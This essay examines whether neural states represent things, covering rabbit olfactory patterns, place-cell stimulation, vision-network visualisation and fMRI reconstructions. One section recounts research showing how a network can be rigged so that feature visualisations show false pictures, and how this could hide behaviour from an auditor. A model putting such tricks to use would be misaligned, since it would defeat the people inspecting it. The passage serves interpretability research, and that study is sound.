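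In *Representations: Who Needs Them?*, Freeman and Skarda concluded that physiology can do without the word "representation". Biologists had traditionally used terms such as "command" and "corollary discharge" instead, which suggest a process rather than a symbol. Skarda had already proposed speaking of self-organising processes that bring an animal and its environment into a certain end state. The experiments seem to favour this view, because the pattern changed while the odorant stayed the same, and one would expect a representation of the odorant to stay the same too.

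The obvious reply is that the pattern represents what the odour means for the rabbit, such as "water is coming", and not the chemical. William Bechtel argues similarly about temperature receptors in his lecture *Representations in the Brain*. Kathleen Akins had pointed out that these receptors respond to whether something is warmer or colder than the background, not to its absolute temperature, and concluded that they don't represent. Bechtel thinks she refuted only one account of what they represent. Detecting that something is too hot may be more useful to an animal than detecting its exact temperature.

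The rabbit experiments, however, don't provide enough evidence for this reply. One odorant came with water and called for licking, so a classifier that separates the two patterns may be picking up the odorant, the expected water or the planned movement. It would help to test two odorants that both come with water, because patterns that represented only the water should be the same for both. Bechtel describes an experiment of this type by Larry Snyder and colleagues, in which the colour of a target signalled whether the animal should look at it or reach for it. Cells in one parietal area fired more before eye movements and cells in another fired more before reaches, although the target's location was the same. The researchers could therefore attribute the firing to the intended movement rather than to attention.

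The simplest version of the reply also has a problem. Skarda and Freeman reported that the entire set of patterns appeared to change when they introduced a new rewarded odorant. An odour that meant water before still meant water afterwards, so its pattern should have stayed the same. A defender could say that its significance had changed because it was no longer the only rewarded odour. But if any change in training can count as a change in significance, the reply no longer predicts anything about the patterns.

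### Drift

Later work gives a different reason to doubt that a representation must keep the same pattern. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2021) recorded for several weeks from single neurons in the mouse piriform cortex, which receives the bulb's output. At any one time, the activity differed enough between odorants to tell them apart. But a linear classifier trained on the first day performed close to chance after 32 days. Making an odour important to the mouse didn't stabilise its pattern. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* reports that smelling an odour every day halved the rate of drift, and Schoonover and colleagues found that the rate rose again once daily exposure stopped.

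A made-up example with four neurons shows how both results can be true:

| | Lemon | Mint |
|---|---|---|
| First day | (5, 1, 3, 3) | (1, 5, 3, 3) |
| A month later | (3, 3, 5, 1) | (3, 3, 1, 5) |

A decoder that subtracts the second number from the first gets +4 for lemon and −4 for mint on the first day. A month later it gets 0 for both, so it cannot tell them apart. A new decoder that compares the third and fourth numbers distinguishes the two odours perfectly.

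So a pattern can change while the odorant and, as far as anyone knows, its significance stay the same. If the mouse still recognises the odour, it is natural to say that the vehicle has changed but the content has not. This weakens Freeman and Skarda's case, because a changed pattern doesn't prove that the earlier one didn't represent the odorant. It weakens the reply equally, because the change doesn't show that the earlier pattern represented the odorant's significance.

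But drift probably doesn't explain the changes in the rabbits. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that the responses of neurons in the bulb stay relatively stable over months, even though new neurons keep joining it throughout a rodent's life. A microscope study of mouse cells doesn't directly check rabbit EEGs, but it makes training a more likely cause of the changes than the passage of time.

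If the piriform cortex represents odours, whatever reads its activity has to adjust as the patterns drift. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) presents a computer model in which random changes in synaptic strength cause drift over days, while a learning rule that works within seconds counteracts it. Ann-Sophie Barwich and colleagues are more sceptical in *Wider Than the Sky*, where they use the piriform cortex to argue against the idea that brains map the world onto fixed patterns. The drift is evidence against a fixed map, but it doesn't settle whether the pattern at a given moment is about an odour. Only an experiment on what the pattern does could help answer that question.

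### Cells that fire for places

In the 1970s John O'Keefe discovered neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Each of these place cells has its own region, called its place field, and the fields of many cells together cover a room or a track. In a different environment the cells remap, so a cell may fire in an unrelated place. Psychologists had suspected since the 1940s that animals navigate with an internal map, and according to Richmond, place cells seem to be part of it.

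An experimenter can work backwards from the firing to the animal's position. First one measures the average firing rate *f*ᵢ(*x*) of each cell *i* at each place *x*. Then one counts the impulses *n*ᵢ from each cell in a short window of length *τ* and asks which place makes those counts most likely. If the cells fire independently and at random around their average rates, the probability of each place is

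*P*(*x* | *n*) ∝ *P*(*x*) ∏ *f*ᵢ(*x*)^*n*ᵢ e^(−*τf*ᵢ(*x*))

where *P*(*x*) is how likely the place was beforehand and the product runs over all the cells. Suppose cell A fires ten times a second at the left end of a track and once a second at the right end, and cell B does the reverse. If A fires twice in a fifth of a second and B is silent, the left end is 100 times as likely as the right, given that both were equally likely to begin with. One impulse from B reduces this to 10 times.

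The location decoded from place cell firing is sometimes one where the animal is not. This is weak evidence that the cells represent that location, since the decoding formula will find a most likely place for any burst of firing, including a meaningless one. Better evidence is that place cells also fire in sequences that repeat the order in which an animal passed through their fields. Researchers call this replay and have linked it to storing and recalling memories. Feldman (2016), in *Actionability and Simulation*, mentions experiments by Pfeiffer and Foster which suggest that rodents may deliberately simulate actions before taking them, though he calls this controversial.

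In one experiment on sleeping animals, the experimenters stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, a nerve pathway involved in reward, whenever a chosen place cell fired. After waking, the animals were more likely to visit that cell's place field. This looks like strong evidence that the cell's activity during sleep was about a place, but the result can be explained without assuming that the activity was about anything. The stimulation may have linked the cell's firing to reward, so that the animal was drawn to the place where the cell fires during waking. The stimulation probably also rewarded activity in other parts of the brain that was correlated with the cell's firing.

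### Stimulating chosen place cells

Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) raise that last objection in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, and they tested place cells more directly. Mice with their heads held still ran along a two-metre track in virtual reality. To get sugar water, they had to wait for three seconds in an unmarked reward zone and lick at least three times. The trial ended if they licked more than ten times elsewhere or ran into the wall at the end of the track. The mice succeeded in 61 per cent of trials. Sato, Kawano and colleagues (2017), in *Hippocampus-Dependent Goal Localization by Head-Fixed Mice in Virtual Reality*, had found that remembering a goal in a similar task depends on the hippocampus.

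The neurons contained one protein that made their activity visible under a microscope and another that made them fire in response to light. In each session, Robinson and colleagues recorded about 600 neurons for fifteen minutes and found about 140 with place fields on the track. They then chose to stimulate either cells with fields in the reward zone, cells with fields near the start, or neurons without place fields. For the next ten minutes, a one-second series of light pulses activated the chosen cells each time the mouse passed the middle of the track. When they targeted place cells, about 14 responded reliably.

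Stimulating reward-zone cells made the mice lick more at that point, well before they reached the reward zone (12 sessions, 8 mice). Stimulating start-zone cells had no such effect, nor did stimulating neurons without place fields, even though more neurons responded in those sessions. Licking increased more when more reward-zone cells responded, but the total number of stimulated neurons didn't predict the increase. Stimulating start-zone cells instead made the mice run past the reward zone more often than in the sessions with reward-zone cells, and spend more time beyond it than before the stimulation, as if they had further to go than they did.

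The evidence for a representational reading is better for place cells than for the olfactory bulb. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the rabbit recordings show information, while the stimulation of place cells shows actual use. To provide comparable evidence, Skarda and Freeman would have had to impose one odour's pattern on the bulb while the rabbit breathed clean air, and see whether it licked. Freeman describes how cells in the olfactory cortex add up signals from thousands of bulb cells, so that the shared rhythm stands out. This makes it plausible that the cortex responds to the bursts, but not that it responds to the differences between odour patterns.

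Place cells can also be active when the animal is somewhere else. According to Skarda and Freeman, the learned odour patterns occur only during a sniff. If so, "response to an odour" describes them about as well as "representation of an odour". In a stimulated mouse, however, place-cell activity can be wrong about where the mouse is. If the reward-zone cells represent the mouse's location, they misrepresent it when they are stimulated in the middle of the track, and the mouse can lose its sugar water by licking early.

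It is less clear what the cells represent. The mouse normally licks in the reward zone and runs near the start, so the results would also fit cells that signal "lick now" and "keep running". Robinson and colleagues note that place cells often carry information about objects, time and value as well as location. According to Richmond, researchers have also disputed whether place cells represent an animal's present location or the direction it intends to move. A track with two reward zones that require different actions would distinguish between some of these possibilities.

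The stimulation probably also activated some untargeted neurons outside the microscope's focus, and it may alter the map it is supposed to test. *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity* describes how repeatedly stimulating a cell at one location can move the cell's place field, and Robinson and colleagues report that remapping caused by their stimulation influenced behaviour. Place cells also drift, so drift can't be what separates them from odour patterns.

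It is surprising that so few cells were enough. Feldman argues that the brain generally relies on groups of 10 to 100 neurons, because patterns involving a whole population would interfere with one another. He cites a result that a concept is best represented by about 24 neurons out of ten million. This is hard to reconcile with Freeman's claim that every neuron in the bulb takes part in every perception. Freeman could answer that the bulb produces one pattern per sniff, so its patterns don't have to share the neurons at the same time.

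### Whether place cells do a representational job

In a 2007 book, Ramsey argued that calling a state a representation explains something only if the state plays the functional role of a representation, which he called its job description. Responding reliably to something isn't enough, because otherwise beta cells in the pancreas would represent blood sugar. A state that responds to certain conditions by triggering something else works as a relay, and we can explain a relay without mentioning content.

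It is unclear how to defend the odour patterns against this objection. A single place cell may be equally hard to defend, since it could be a detector that makes the mouse lick. Robinson and colleagues stimulated a group of cells with similar place fields, and their result is compatible with the group acting as a switch. The best reply is that a map works through the relations among its parts, and Ramsey accepts map-like structures as genuine representations. Replay supports this reply because it preserves the order of places, and a set of separate detectors could work without doing so. The mice that overshot also fit this reply, if they ran too far because the stimulation lowered their estimate of how far they had come.

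Richmond rejects the demand itself, because he thinks representational language can be useful before anyone has defined representation. Researchers describe part of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical device, in terms of the irregularity in the Moon's motion that it reproduces, and they needn't first decide whether gears can be about the Moon. This is a good defence of how neuroscientists talk about place cells. But it would also justify talk of odour maps in the bulb, so we can't use it to decide whether representational language is more than useful in one of the two cases.

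### Codes and maps

In a 2019 article, the neuroscientist Romain Brette criticised the widespread habit of saying that neurons encode things. He argues that when an experimenter finds that a firing rate corresponds to some property, the correspondence usually depends on details of the experiment that aren't reflected in the firing rate. An experimenter who knows the code can tell what the firing means, but the brain can't look up the meaning this way because it has no independent access to the property. Brette also objects that such codes don't represent relations between things, and that neurons affect each other through impulses, whereas a firing rate is something an observer measures over a period.

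Remapping illustrates Brette's point about context, since a place cell's firing doesn't identify a place unless one knows which room the animal is in. But the rest of the population can supply that context, because the cells as a group form a largely different map for each environment. Replay sequences also have the relational structure that Brette finds missing in a list of separate codes. The stimulation experiment doesn't rely on correspondence alone, because the researchers produced impulses and observed what the mouse did next. Brette's criticism applies much more directly to a study that stops at decoding, as the rabbit experiments did.

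Map-like structures in the brain are the target of Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*. Some philosophers hold that representations are physical parts of the brain's mechanisms, and that map-like ones can explain behaviour because their physical structure both has effects and determines what they represent. In that case, Facchin argues, it should be possible to observe them. He uses a standard analysis with four conditions:

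- The structure resembles its target. Each part of it corresponds to one part of the target, and one relation among the parts matches one relation in the target throughout.
- This resemblance guides action, so a better resemblance makes success more likely.
- It can guide action even when the target is absent.
- The system can detect errors that the structure causes.

Facchin concludes that nothing observed so far in the responses of single neurons, maps on the brain's surface or activation spaces meets the requirements. Philosophers on the other side answer that experimenters routinely observe and manipulate neural representations. Experiments on place cells partly support them. Replay occurs when the animal isn't in the places being replayed, and a mouse that licks too early can find out that no sugar water comes.

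Resemblance is harder to establish. A place cell that fires for different places in different rooms is like a dot on a map that stands for both Paris and Rome, which is Facchin's example of a bad map. One reply is that the parts of the map are patterns across many cells, but then some relation between the patterns has to match distance. Patterns for neighbouring places share active cells, so overlap is a candidate, but it only works for short distances. If every place field were 40 centimetres wide, the patterns for two places would share no cells whether the places were 50 or 150 centimetres apart. The order of firing in replay could cover longer distances, because a sequence passes through the places in between.

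That would still not show that the resemblance guides action. To show that, an experimenter would have to scramble the order of replay while leaving the individual cells intact, and find that the animal navigates worse. Robinson and colleagues instead changed which cells fired at a given point. So Facchin's doubt about maps is reasonable, but it doesn't extend to every kind of representation, and he acknowledges that neuroscientists also invoke other kinds. Even without a map, the cells that made a mouse lick too early could represent the reward zone.

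## Pictures computed from the activations of vision networks

To find out where a place cell fires, an experimenter has to put the mouse in many places and record. In an artificial vision network, a researcher can calculate how a small change to any pixel would affect any unit, and can therefore work backwards from activations to a picture. People often interpret these pictures as showing what the network sees. The two main procedures are inversion, which searches for an image that produces a particular activation vector in a layer, and feature visualisation, which searches for an image that makes a single unit as active as possible.

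### Matching a whole activation vector

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, worked with a network that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Let *F*(*x*) be the activation vector that an image *x* produces at some layer, and *h* the vector to invert. The procedure looks for the image that minimises

‖*F*(*x*) − *h*‖² + *λR*(*x*)

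The first term is the squared distance between the activations the image produces and the ones it should produce. *R*, the regulariser, is a penalty on images that look unnatural, and *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. The search has four steps:

1. Show the network a photograph and record *h* at the chosen layer.
2. Start again with an image of random noise.
3. Calculate, for every pixel, whether raising or lowering its value would reduce the total. Backpropagation, the method that normally adjusts a network's weights, can do this while the weights stay fixed.
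4. Change all the pixels slightly in those directions, and repeat until the total stops falling.

The photograph plays no part after the first step, so anything specific to it in the final picture must have come through *h*.

Mahendran and Vedaldi ran this on 100 photographs for each layer. The early layers preserved almost all of the image. The images recovered from the convolutional layers, which make up most of the network, were all recognisable photographs but grew blurrier with depth. Those recovered from the last few layers were arrangements of parts similar to those in the original. For a photograph of a flamingo, they showed several flamingos or pieces of flamingo at different positions and sizes. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to do the inversion and recovered colours and rough outlines even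 from the probabilities that a network assigned to its classes.

### What the regulariser adds

An example with two pixels shows why the procedure needs *R*. Suppose a layer consists of one unit that adds the two pixels together, and the photograph has the values (10, 0), a sharp edge. The unit's activation is 10, but any other pair with that sum, such as (5, 5) or (2, 8), gives the same activation. If the search starts from the noise (1, 5) and has no regulariser, it raises both pixels equally until they add up to 10, at (3, 7). The difference of 4 between the pixels is left over from the noise, because the unit doesn't respond to differences. If *R* is the squared difference between the pixels, the search ends at (5, 5), a flat grey. Both results match the activation exactly, but neither contains the photograph's edge.

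Mahendran and Vedaldi's main regulariser works in much the same way. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels,

*R*(*x*) = Σ [(*x*ᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − *x*ᵢ,ⱼ)² + (*x*ᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − *x*ᵢ,ⱼ)²]

and so favours smooth images. A further penalty keeps the pixel values within a normal range. They measured error as the distance between the intended and the actual activations, relative to the average distance between the activations of two different photographs. At the last layer the error was 8.5 per cent with the strong smoothness penalty they chose, and 5.3 per cent with a penalty a hundred times weaker. They report that considerably weaker regularisation still gives very accurate inversions, but the images barely resemble natural ones. In other words, the picture that looks more like a photograph is the worse match to the activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi say openly that they chose the strength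 of the penalty partly by eye, since they wanted pictures that people could interpret.

The network's input has about 155,000 numbers (227 by 227 pixels in three colours) and its last layer has 1,000, so many different images must produce the same output. Many images of cats have to produce the same concept-like state, so this overlap isn't a defect, but it matters which other images produce that state too.

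### Exciting a single unit

Feature visualisation uses the same kind of search with a different goal. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) starts from noise and changes the pixels to raise the activation of one unit, or of one channel (a set of units that apply the same weights at different positions). The search has no target vector, so the picture doesn't depict any state the network was in when it processed a photograph. The picture usually makes the unit far more active than any photograph would.

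Without a regulariser, this search produces an image that the unit responds to strongly but that is full of noise and fine repetitive patterns. Olah and colleagues suspect that such images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly in ways that make a network misclassify them. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses the same search technique both to visualise units and to generate adversarial examples.

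Olah and colleagues rank the remedies by strength. Mild ones penalise fine detail, or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at every step so that only robust patterns survive. The strongest use a model of what real photographs look like and give the most realistic pictures, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may then be impossible to tell what came from the network and what came from the model of photographs.

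One picture can also mislead about the range of things that excite a unit. A visualisation of one channel looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When Olah and colleagues generated several varied pictures, some had no eyes, and they concluded that the channel responds mostly to fur texture. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. But Olah and colleagues note that generating varied pictures can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes.

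The problem persists in newer methods. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) describe many current visualisations as unrecognisable and try to improve them by matching the statistics of features in real images. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects that hand-made regularisers may introduce biases from outside the network, and proposes EnergyDPS instead. A better regulariser may well pick a more typical image from the set, but if a unit responds equally to a photograph and to a patch of noise, its activation can't be the reason for choosing the photograph.

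Researchers can also look for real photographs that excite a unit. This avoids synthetic patterns, but a photograph contains many things besides the one that excites the unit. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that many features in early layers responded to only a few small patches, sometimes just one. Whole photographs were uninformative for these features, so the paper shows the patches instead.

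### Noise with the activations of a photograph

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, left out the regulariser to see what other images produce matching activations. In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to a person. A model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces nearly the same activations at some layer of a network. Because each layer depends only on the one before, the later layers match as well, and the network gives both images the same label.

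Feather and colleagues made metamers for ten vision networks and had about twenty people per experiment sort them into 16 categories. Metamers from early layers closely resembled the original photographs. Those from the last layers often looked like noise, and people categorised them at close to chance level, while the networks classified them as well as they did the photographs. Poorly matched activations don't explain the result. The researchers kept only metamers whose activations were far closer to the original's than chance would produce, and the remaining variation in how closely they matched didn't predict which ones people could recognise.

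The effect also appeared in networks that learn without labels, and in two speech networks, where metamers from late layers sounded like noise. Training on adversarial examples made the metamers more recognisable, though never as recognisable as photographs. Adding a smoothness penalty like Mahendran and Vedaldi's helped too, but less, so the penalty had hidden part of the difference between networks and people.

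Most metamers made from a standard network's late layers were also unrecognisable to other networks, which suggests that each network is insensitive to some differences only because of how its own training turned out. People may have similar quirks, but Feather and colleagues couldn't test this because making a person's metamers in the same way would require access to every neuron. They argue that changes in training and design reduced the quirks, so a system can recognise things without having so many. *MAME* uses human judgements in the search for metamers, which may eventually allow a fairer comparison.

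These results limit what one can infer from similarities between networks and brains. Three of the first five networks were among the top four on a benchmark for predicting neural responses, and across 26 networks the benchmark scores did not correlate significantly with how recognisable the metamers were. Feather and colleagues note that a network that fails the test may still share representations with the brain, but those representations can't be enough to account for human recognition.

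A late activation may still be about dogs even if a patch of noise can produce it. If content depends on function, the network may represent a dog in both cases and be wrong about the noise, much as it is wrong about the altered panda. The training photographs included no such noise, so calling this an error requires appealing to what the makers wanted the network to do, as well as to the examples it learned from. But the metamers do show that the content "dog" isn't tied to a particular look. A dog-like picture computed from the activation is only one of the images that produce it, and is found by using a preference for natural images.

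### A network built to show the Mona Lisa

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed how far a visualisation can come apart from what a network normally does. They took a unit that responds to feathers and replaced it with a small circuit that still responds to feathers in photographs, but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. The circuit includes a detector *e*, which is 1 for natural images and 0 for the synthetic images that occur during a visualisation. If *f* is the activation of the feather unit, *d* that of a doughnut unit and *k* a large constant, the new unit computes

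*a* = ReLU(*f* − *k*(1 − *e*)) + ReLU(*d* − *ke*)

If *f* = 8, *d* = 2 and *k* = 100, then for a photograph the second term is ReLU(2 − 100) = 0, so *a* = 8, the value of the feather unit. During a visualisation, the first term is ReLU(8 − 100) = 0, so *a* = 2, the value of the doughnut unit. The search starts from noise and never reaches a natural image, so *e* stays at 0 and *a* can increase only if the image becomes more like a doughnut.

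With such circuits, Geirhos and colleagues could make every unit in the last layer show another unit's picture, or an arbitrary one such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. They also manipulated the pictures without a detector, by adding units that stay inactive for photographs and switch on only at the unusually high activations that visualisation produces. In another network, this made all 512 units in one layer give nearly the same picture without changing accuracy. A company could in principle use such tricks to hide something from an auditor, although Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether this will become realistic.

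They then looked for a similar separation in an ordinary, unaltered network. If a visualisation of the "cat" unit explains how the network classifies cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They compared activations layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Visualisations scored close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, so in the middle of the network a cat visualisation was about as similar to a photograph of a pizza as to one of a cat. The similarity rose only in the last third.

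This test covered only output units in one network. A low score means that the picture is poor evidence about why photographs excite the unit, though the picture may still show something that does excite it. For example, a line drawing and a photograph of a cat might both excite the unit, the drawing through its outlines and the photograph through the cat's fur.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on predicting a unit's responses from the images that make it most and least active. Someone who knows those images and the two activations, but otherwise only that the unit belongs to a neural network, is not guaranteed to predict its response to a new image better than by guessing halfway between the two activations. This is a bit like guessing a town's altitude from the location and height of its country's highest and lowest points. The theorem only rules out a guarantee, so visualisations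 may still be informative in practice. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always together with other evidence, such as real photographs.

### From categories to concepts

Real photographs raise a difficulty of their own, which Kreiman (2019) demonstrated with a small network in *What do neurons really want?*. He trained the network to distinguish six categories: cells, Labradors, fire ants, sports cars, roses and ice. He then showed it faces and houses. A linear classifier using only the network's six outputs could tell faces from houses 86 per cent of the time. The most useful output was the one for sports cars, which responded more to faces than to houses.

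This unit responds about ten times as strongly to sports cars as to faces, but a neuroscientist who recorded from a cell like it and showed the animal only faces and houses might call it a face cell. Kreiman also computed an image that excited the "Labrador" unit of a larger network more than any of 1,846 photographs of Labradors did. The image looked like a collection of distorted, Labrador-like patches. He cites experiments on the visual cortex in which synthetic images likewise excited neurons at least as strongly as natural ones.

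Kreiman concludes that a preference for one category doesn't show semantic coding, where "semantic" means an abstract meaning that goes beyond appearance. A semantic cell in this sense should respond similarly to a tennis ball and a tennis racquet, which look different, and differently to a tennis ball and a lemon, which look alike. A semantic description in the sense of section one requires only that the state be about something, which could be a visual shape. Kreiman's argument therefore leaves open that the "rose" unit represents a look that roses tend to have.

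Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes the best-known case of a human brain cell responding to a particular person, from a 2005 study by Quiroga and colleagues. A cell in a patient's hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including in costume as Catwoman, to drawings of her, and to her written name, but not to other famous actors. Kreiman finds cells that respond to both a picture and a name particularly striking, because the look of a face can't explain a response to letters. He adds that these responses come later than visual categorisation and probably have more to do with memory or emotion.

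Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, reported similar units in CLIP, an OpenAI vision network trained on images together with text. One responds to photographs of spiders, to Spider-Man in costume or in a comic, and to an image of the word "spider". They reported that a face-sensitive unit in an older network, by contrast, hardly responded to drawings of faces.

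The CLIP unit passes the part of Kreiman's test that concerns things that look different. It fits his formal definition less well, since that counts as semantic only what the standard family of vision models can't explain. The CLIP network that Goh and colleagues studied is an enlarged version of one of those models, trained differently, so what counts as semantic now depends on which training one allows. It is also unclear whether the unit is about Spider-Man, spiders or whatever people tend to describe with the word "spider". Testing it on photographs of Spider-Man's alter ego without the costume would help to decide.

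There is some evidence that CLIP uses such units. OpenAI describes a "finance" unit that responds to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". Adding those characters to a photograph of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. This is a cruder intervention than stimulating chosen place cells, since the characters affect other units as well. If the unit is about money, it may have responded correctly to the dollar signs in the picture, and the mistake was to classify the dog by them.

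A concept need not have its own unit. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but they never found a San Francisco unit. They suspect that the information lies in a direction across many units or in something more complicated, which a visualisation of single units would miss.

### When an activation is an image

In the early layers of a convolutional network, an activation can literally be an image. The units form a grid in which each responds to a small patch of the photograph, and the next layer combines the outputs of neighbouring units. The network therefore uses the spatial relations among its units, as Mallory requires of a structural representation. The T network had no operation that did this. Metamers from the early convolutional layers look like the original, so a picture computed from those layers fairly shows what they contain.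 Inversion alone wouldn't show this, since a photograph can also be recovered from an encrypted file. At this stage the activation is an image of a pattern of light and colour, whether or not the pattern comes from a flamingo.

In the last layers, calling an activation "an image of a flamingo" can at best mean that the activation is about a flamingo, as the word "flamingo" is. The evidence for that has to come from how the network responds to many flamingos and to things that resemble them, and from interventions on the activation. The reconstructed picture adds little, and it can suggest content that the activation doesn't have. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions contained several birds, but this doesn't show that the activation represented a flock. A picture has to show some number of birds in some arrangement, and the search had to supply both because the activation largely didn't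 specify them.

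## Pictures reconstructed from brain scans

Researchers record brain activity while people look at thousands of pictures, then train a model to reconstruct the pictures from the activity. They can't invert a brain the way they invert an artificial network, because nobody can calculate how a small change to one pixel would affect a neuron in a person's head. The best results look like photographs of roughly what the person saw. People draw at least three conclusions from these results: that a computer can reconstruct the picture from the scan, that part of the brain contains a picture, and that the person has an image in mind. Evidence for one of these conclusions is not necessarily evidence for the others.

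### What the scanner measures

Functional MRI measures the activity of neurons indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of cortex become more active, they use more energy, and over the next few seconds nearby blood vessels supply more oxygen-rich blood than the neurons need. The extra oxygen changes the blood's magnetic properties, and the scanner records the change as one number for each voxel, a small block of tissue. In the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which much recent work uses, a voxel is 1.8 millimetres across and contains roughly a hundred thousand neurons.

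A reconstruction starts from a quantity related to metabolic energy, but the amount of energy reveals almost nothing about the picture. Researchers estimate how strongly each voxel responded and normalise the estimates, which typically removes each voxel's overall level. Suppose a picture of a giraffe gives two voxels the normalised values (2, −1) and a picture of an aeroplane gives them (−1, 2). Both total 1, so only the pattern across the voxels distinguishes the pictures.

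### From voxels to a picture

For a well-known early system, Nishimoto and colleagues (2011) scanned people as they watched two hours of film clips, and fitted a model that predicted each voxel's response from the movement of light and dark patterns in the clips. They then recorded responses to nine minutes of test clips, averaged over ten showings. To reconstruct each test clip, they searched a large library of YouTube videos for the hundred clips whose predicted responses best matched the recorded ones, and averaged those clips into a blurry film. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, describe this as retrieval rather than reconstruction in the current sense. They also found that many frames of the test clips were nearly identical to training frames, probably because neighbouring frames of one film ended up in both the training and test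 sets.

Newer systems use an image generator. Takagi and Nishimoto (2023) worked with the NSD, for which eight people each spent 30 to 40 hours in a scanner and looked at up to 10,000 photographs. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert every training photograph into latent variables, which are lists of numbers that a generator can turn into a picture. One list comes from the pixels. The other is CLIP's encoding of captions that people wrote for the photograph.
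2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the latent variables *z* from the voxels *x*, so that *ẑ* = *Wx*.
3. For a new scan, predict both lists. The generator, Stable Diffusion, draws a rough image from the pixel list and reworks it into a detailed picture guided by the caption list.

The standard test, as *Neurons++* (2026) describes it, uses 1,000 photographs that all eight people saw and that are not in the training set. Researchers average the scans from repeated viewings of each test photograph.

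*Brain-IT* (Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the strongest recent systems. The system sorts about 40,000 voxels into 128 groups that play similar roles in different people's brains, and predicts features for individual patches of the picture. One branch inverts predicted features of a vision network to get a coarse layout, which a generator then fills in. The training data include about 120,000 photographs that nobody viewed in a scanner, paired with responses that another model predicted. Beliy and colleagues report that an hour of scanning from a new person gives results comparable to those of earlier systems with 40 hours.

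Most published scores come from two-way identification, in which a reconstruction counts as correct if its features are closer to those of the true photograph than to those of another one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. In Beliy and colleagues' comparison, Takagi and Nishimoto's method scores between 79 and 86 per cent on four versions of this test, and MindEye2, a 2024 system, scores between 93 and 99. The reconstructions match the photographs much less closely pixel by pixel, with a correlation of 0.25 for Takagi and Nishimoto's method and 0.32 for MindEye2. Beliy and colleagues report that Brain-IT outperforms earlier systems on all standard measures.

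### Forty kinds of photograph

A high identification score doesn't require an accurate picture. Suppose the test photographs fall evenly into *k* categories, and a system recognises the category perfectly but nothing else. It wins every comparison with a photograph from another category and half of those within the category, so its score is

(1 − 1/*k*) + ½ · 1/*k*

The formula gives 75 per cent with two categories and 95 per cent with ten. When Shirakawa and colleagues plotted the caption encodings of the NSD photographs, they found only about 40 clusters, each of which could be described by a single word such as "giraffe" or "tennis". The test photographs fell largely into the same clusters as the training photographs and often had a similar layout. With 40 equal categories the formula gives 98.75 per cent, which is higher than MindEye2's score on any of the four versions. Such scores therefore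 can't rule out that MindEye2 recognises only categories, though they don't show that it does.

Shirakawa and colleagues therefore removed one cluster at a time from the training data, such as all the skiing photographs, and checked whether the regression could still place scans of people viewing skiing photographs in the right cluster. Accuracy was often 0 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. A control trained on the same number of photographs, with no cluster missing, did far better, so a shortage of data can't explain the failure. Two-way identification often stayed above chance even for the missing clusters.

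The regression's form explains much of this. Its prediction is always a weighted sum of the training photographs' latent variables,

*ẑ* = *m*₁*z*₁ + *m*₂*z*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*z*ₙ

and the new scan affects only the weights *m*. Imagine latent variables with three numbers, for giraffes, aeroplanes and skis. If the training photographs have the values (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), every possible prediction has a zero in third place, and no scan whatever can produce skis. Real latent variables are less tidy. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, point out that the practical constraint is the regression's tendency to shrink its predictions towards the main directions of variation in the training set. Shirakawa and colleagues call the effect output dimension collapse, and argue that it can affect nonlinear models as well.

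The generator hides the problem because it has learned from a huge number of photographs and can turn the choice of one of 40 clusters, just over five bits of information, into a sharp picture of a giraffe in convincing grass. Shirakawa and colleagues tested this by shuffling each voxel's values across the test scans, so that the scans no longer contained information about which photograph the person had seen. Following a procedure from Takagi and Nishimoto's paper, they then generated five pictures and kept the one most similar to the true photograph. Some of the selected pictures were still convincing, but their information about the target came from the selection step. The published examples show that the procedure can mislead, but not how often it does.

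They also gave the generators the true latent variables, as if the regression had been perfect. With these, Takagi and Nishimoto's method and a similar one called Brain-Diffuser produced pictures that showed the right kind of thing but didn't look much like the originals. So even predicting those variables perfectly from brain activity would not have reproduced the picture the person saw.

Another part of the criticism is weaker. Both methods did badly on Deeprecon, a dataset whose test photographs come from categories absent from the training set, and produced realistic scenes from scans of people viewing simple geometric shapes. An older method, iCNN, worked on both datasets. But iCNN and Deeprecon come from the laboratory of Yukiyasu Kamitani, the senior author of the criticism, and Deeprecon has only 1,200 training photographs and was recorded with a weaker scanner. The experiment with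 missing clusters is more persuasive because it uses only the NSD.

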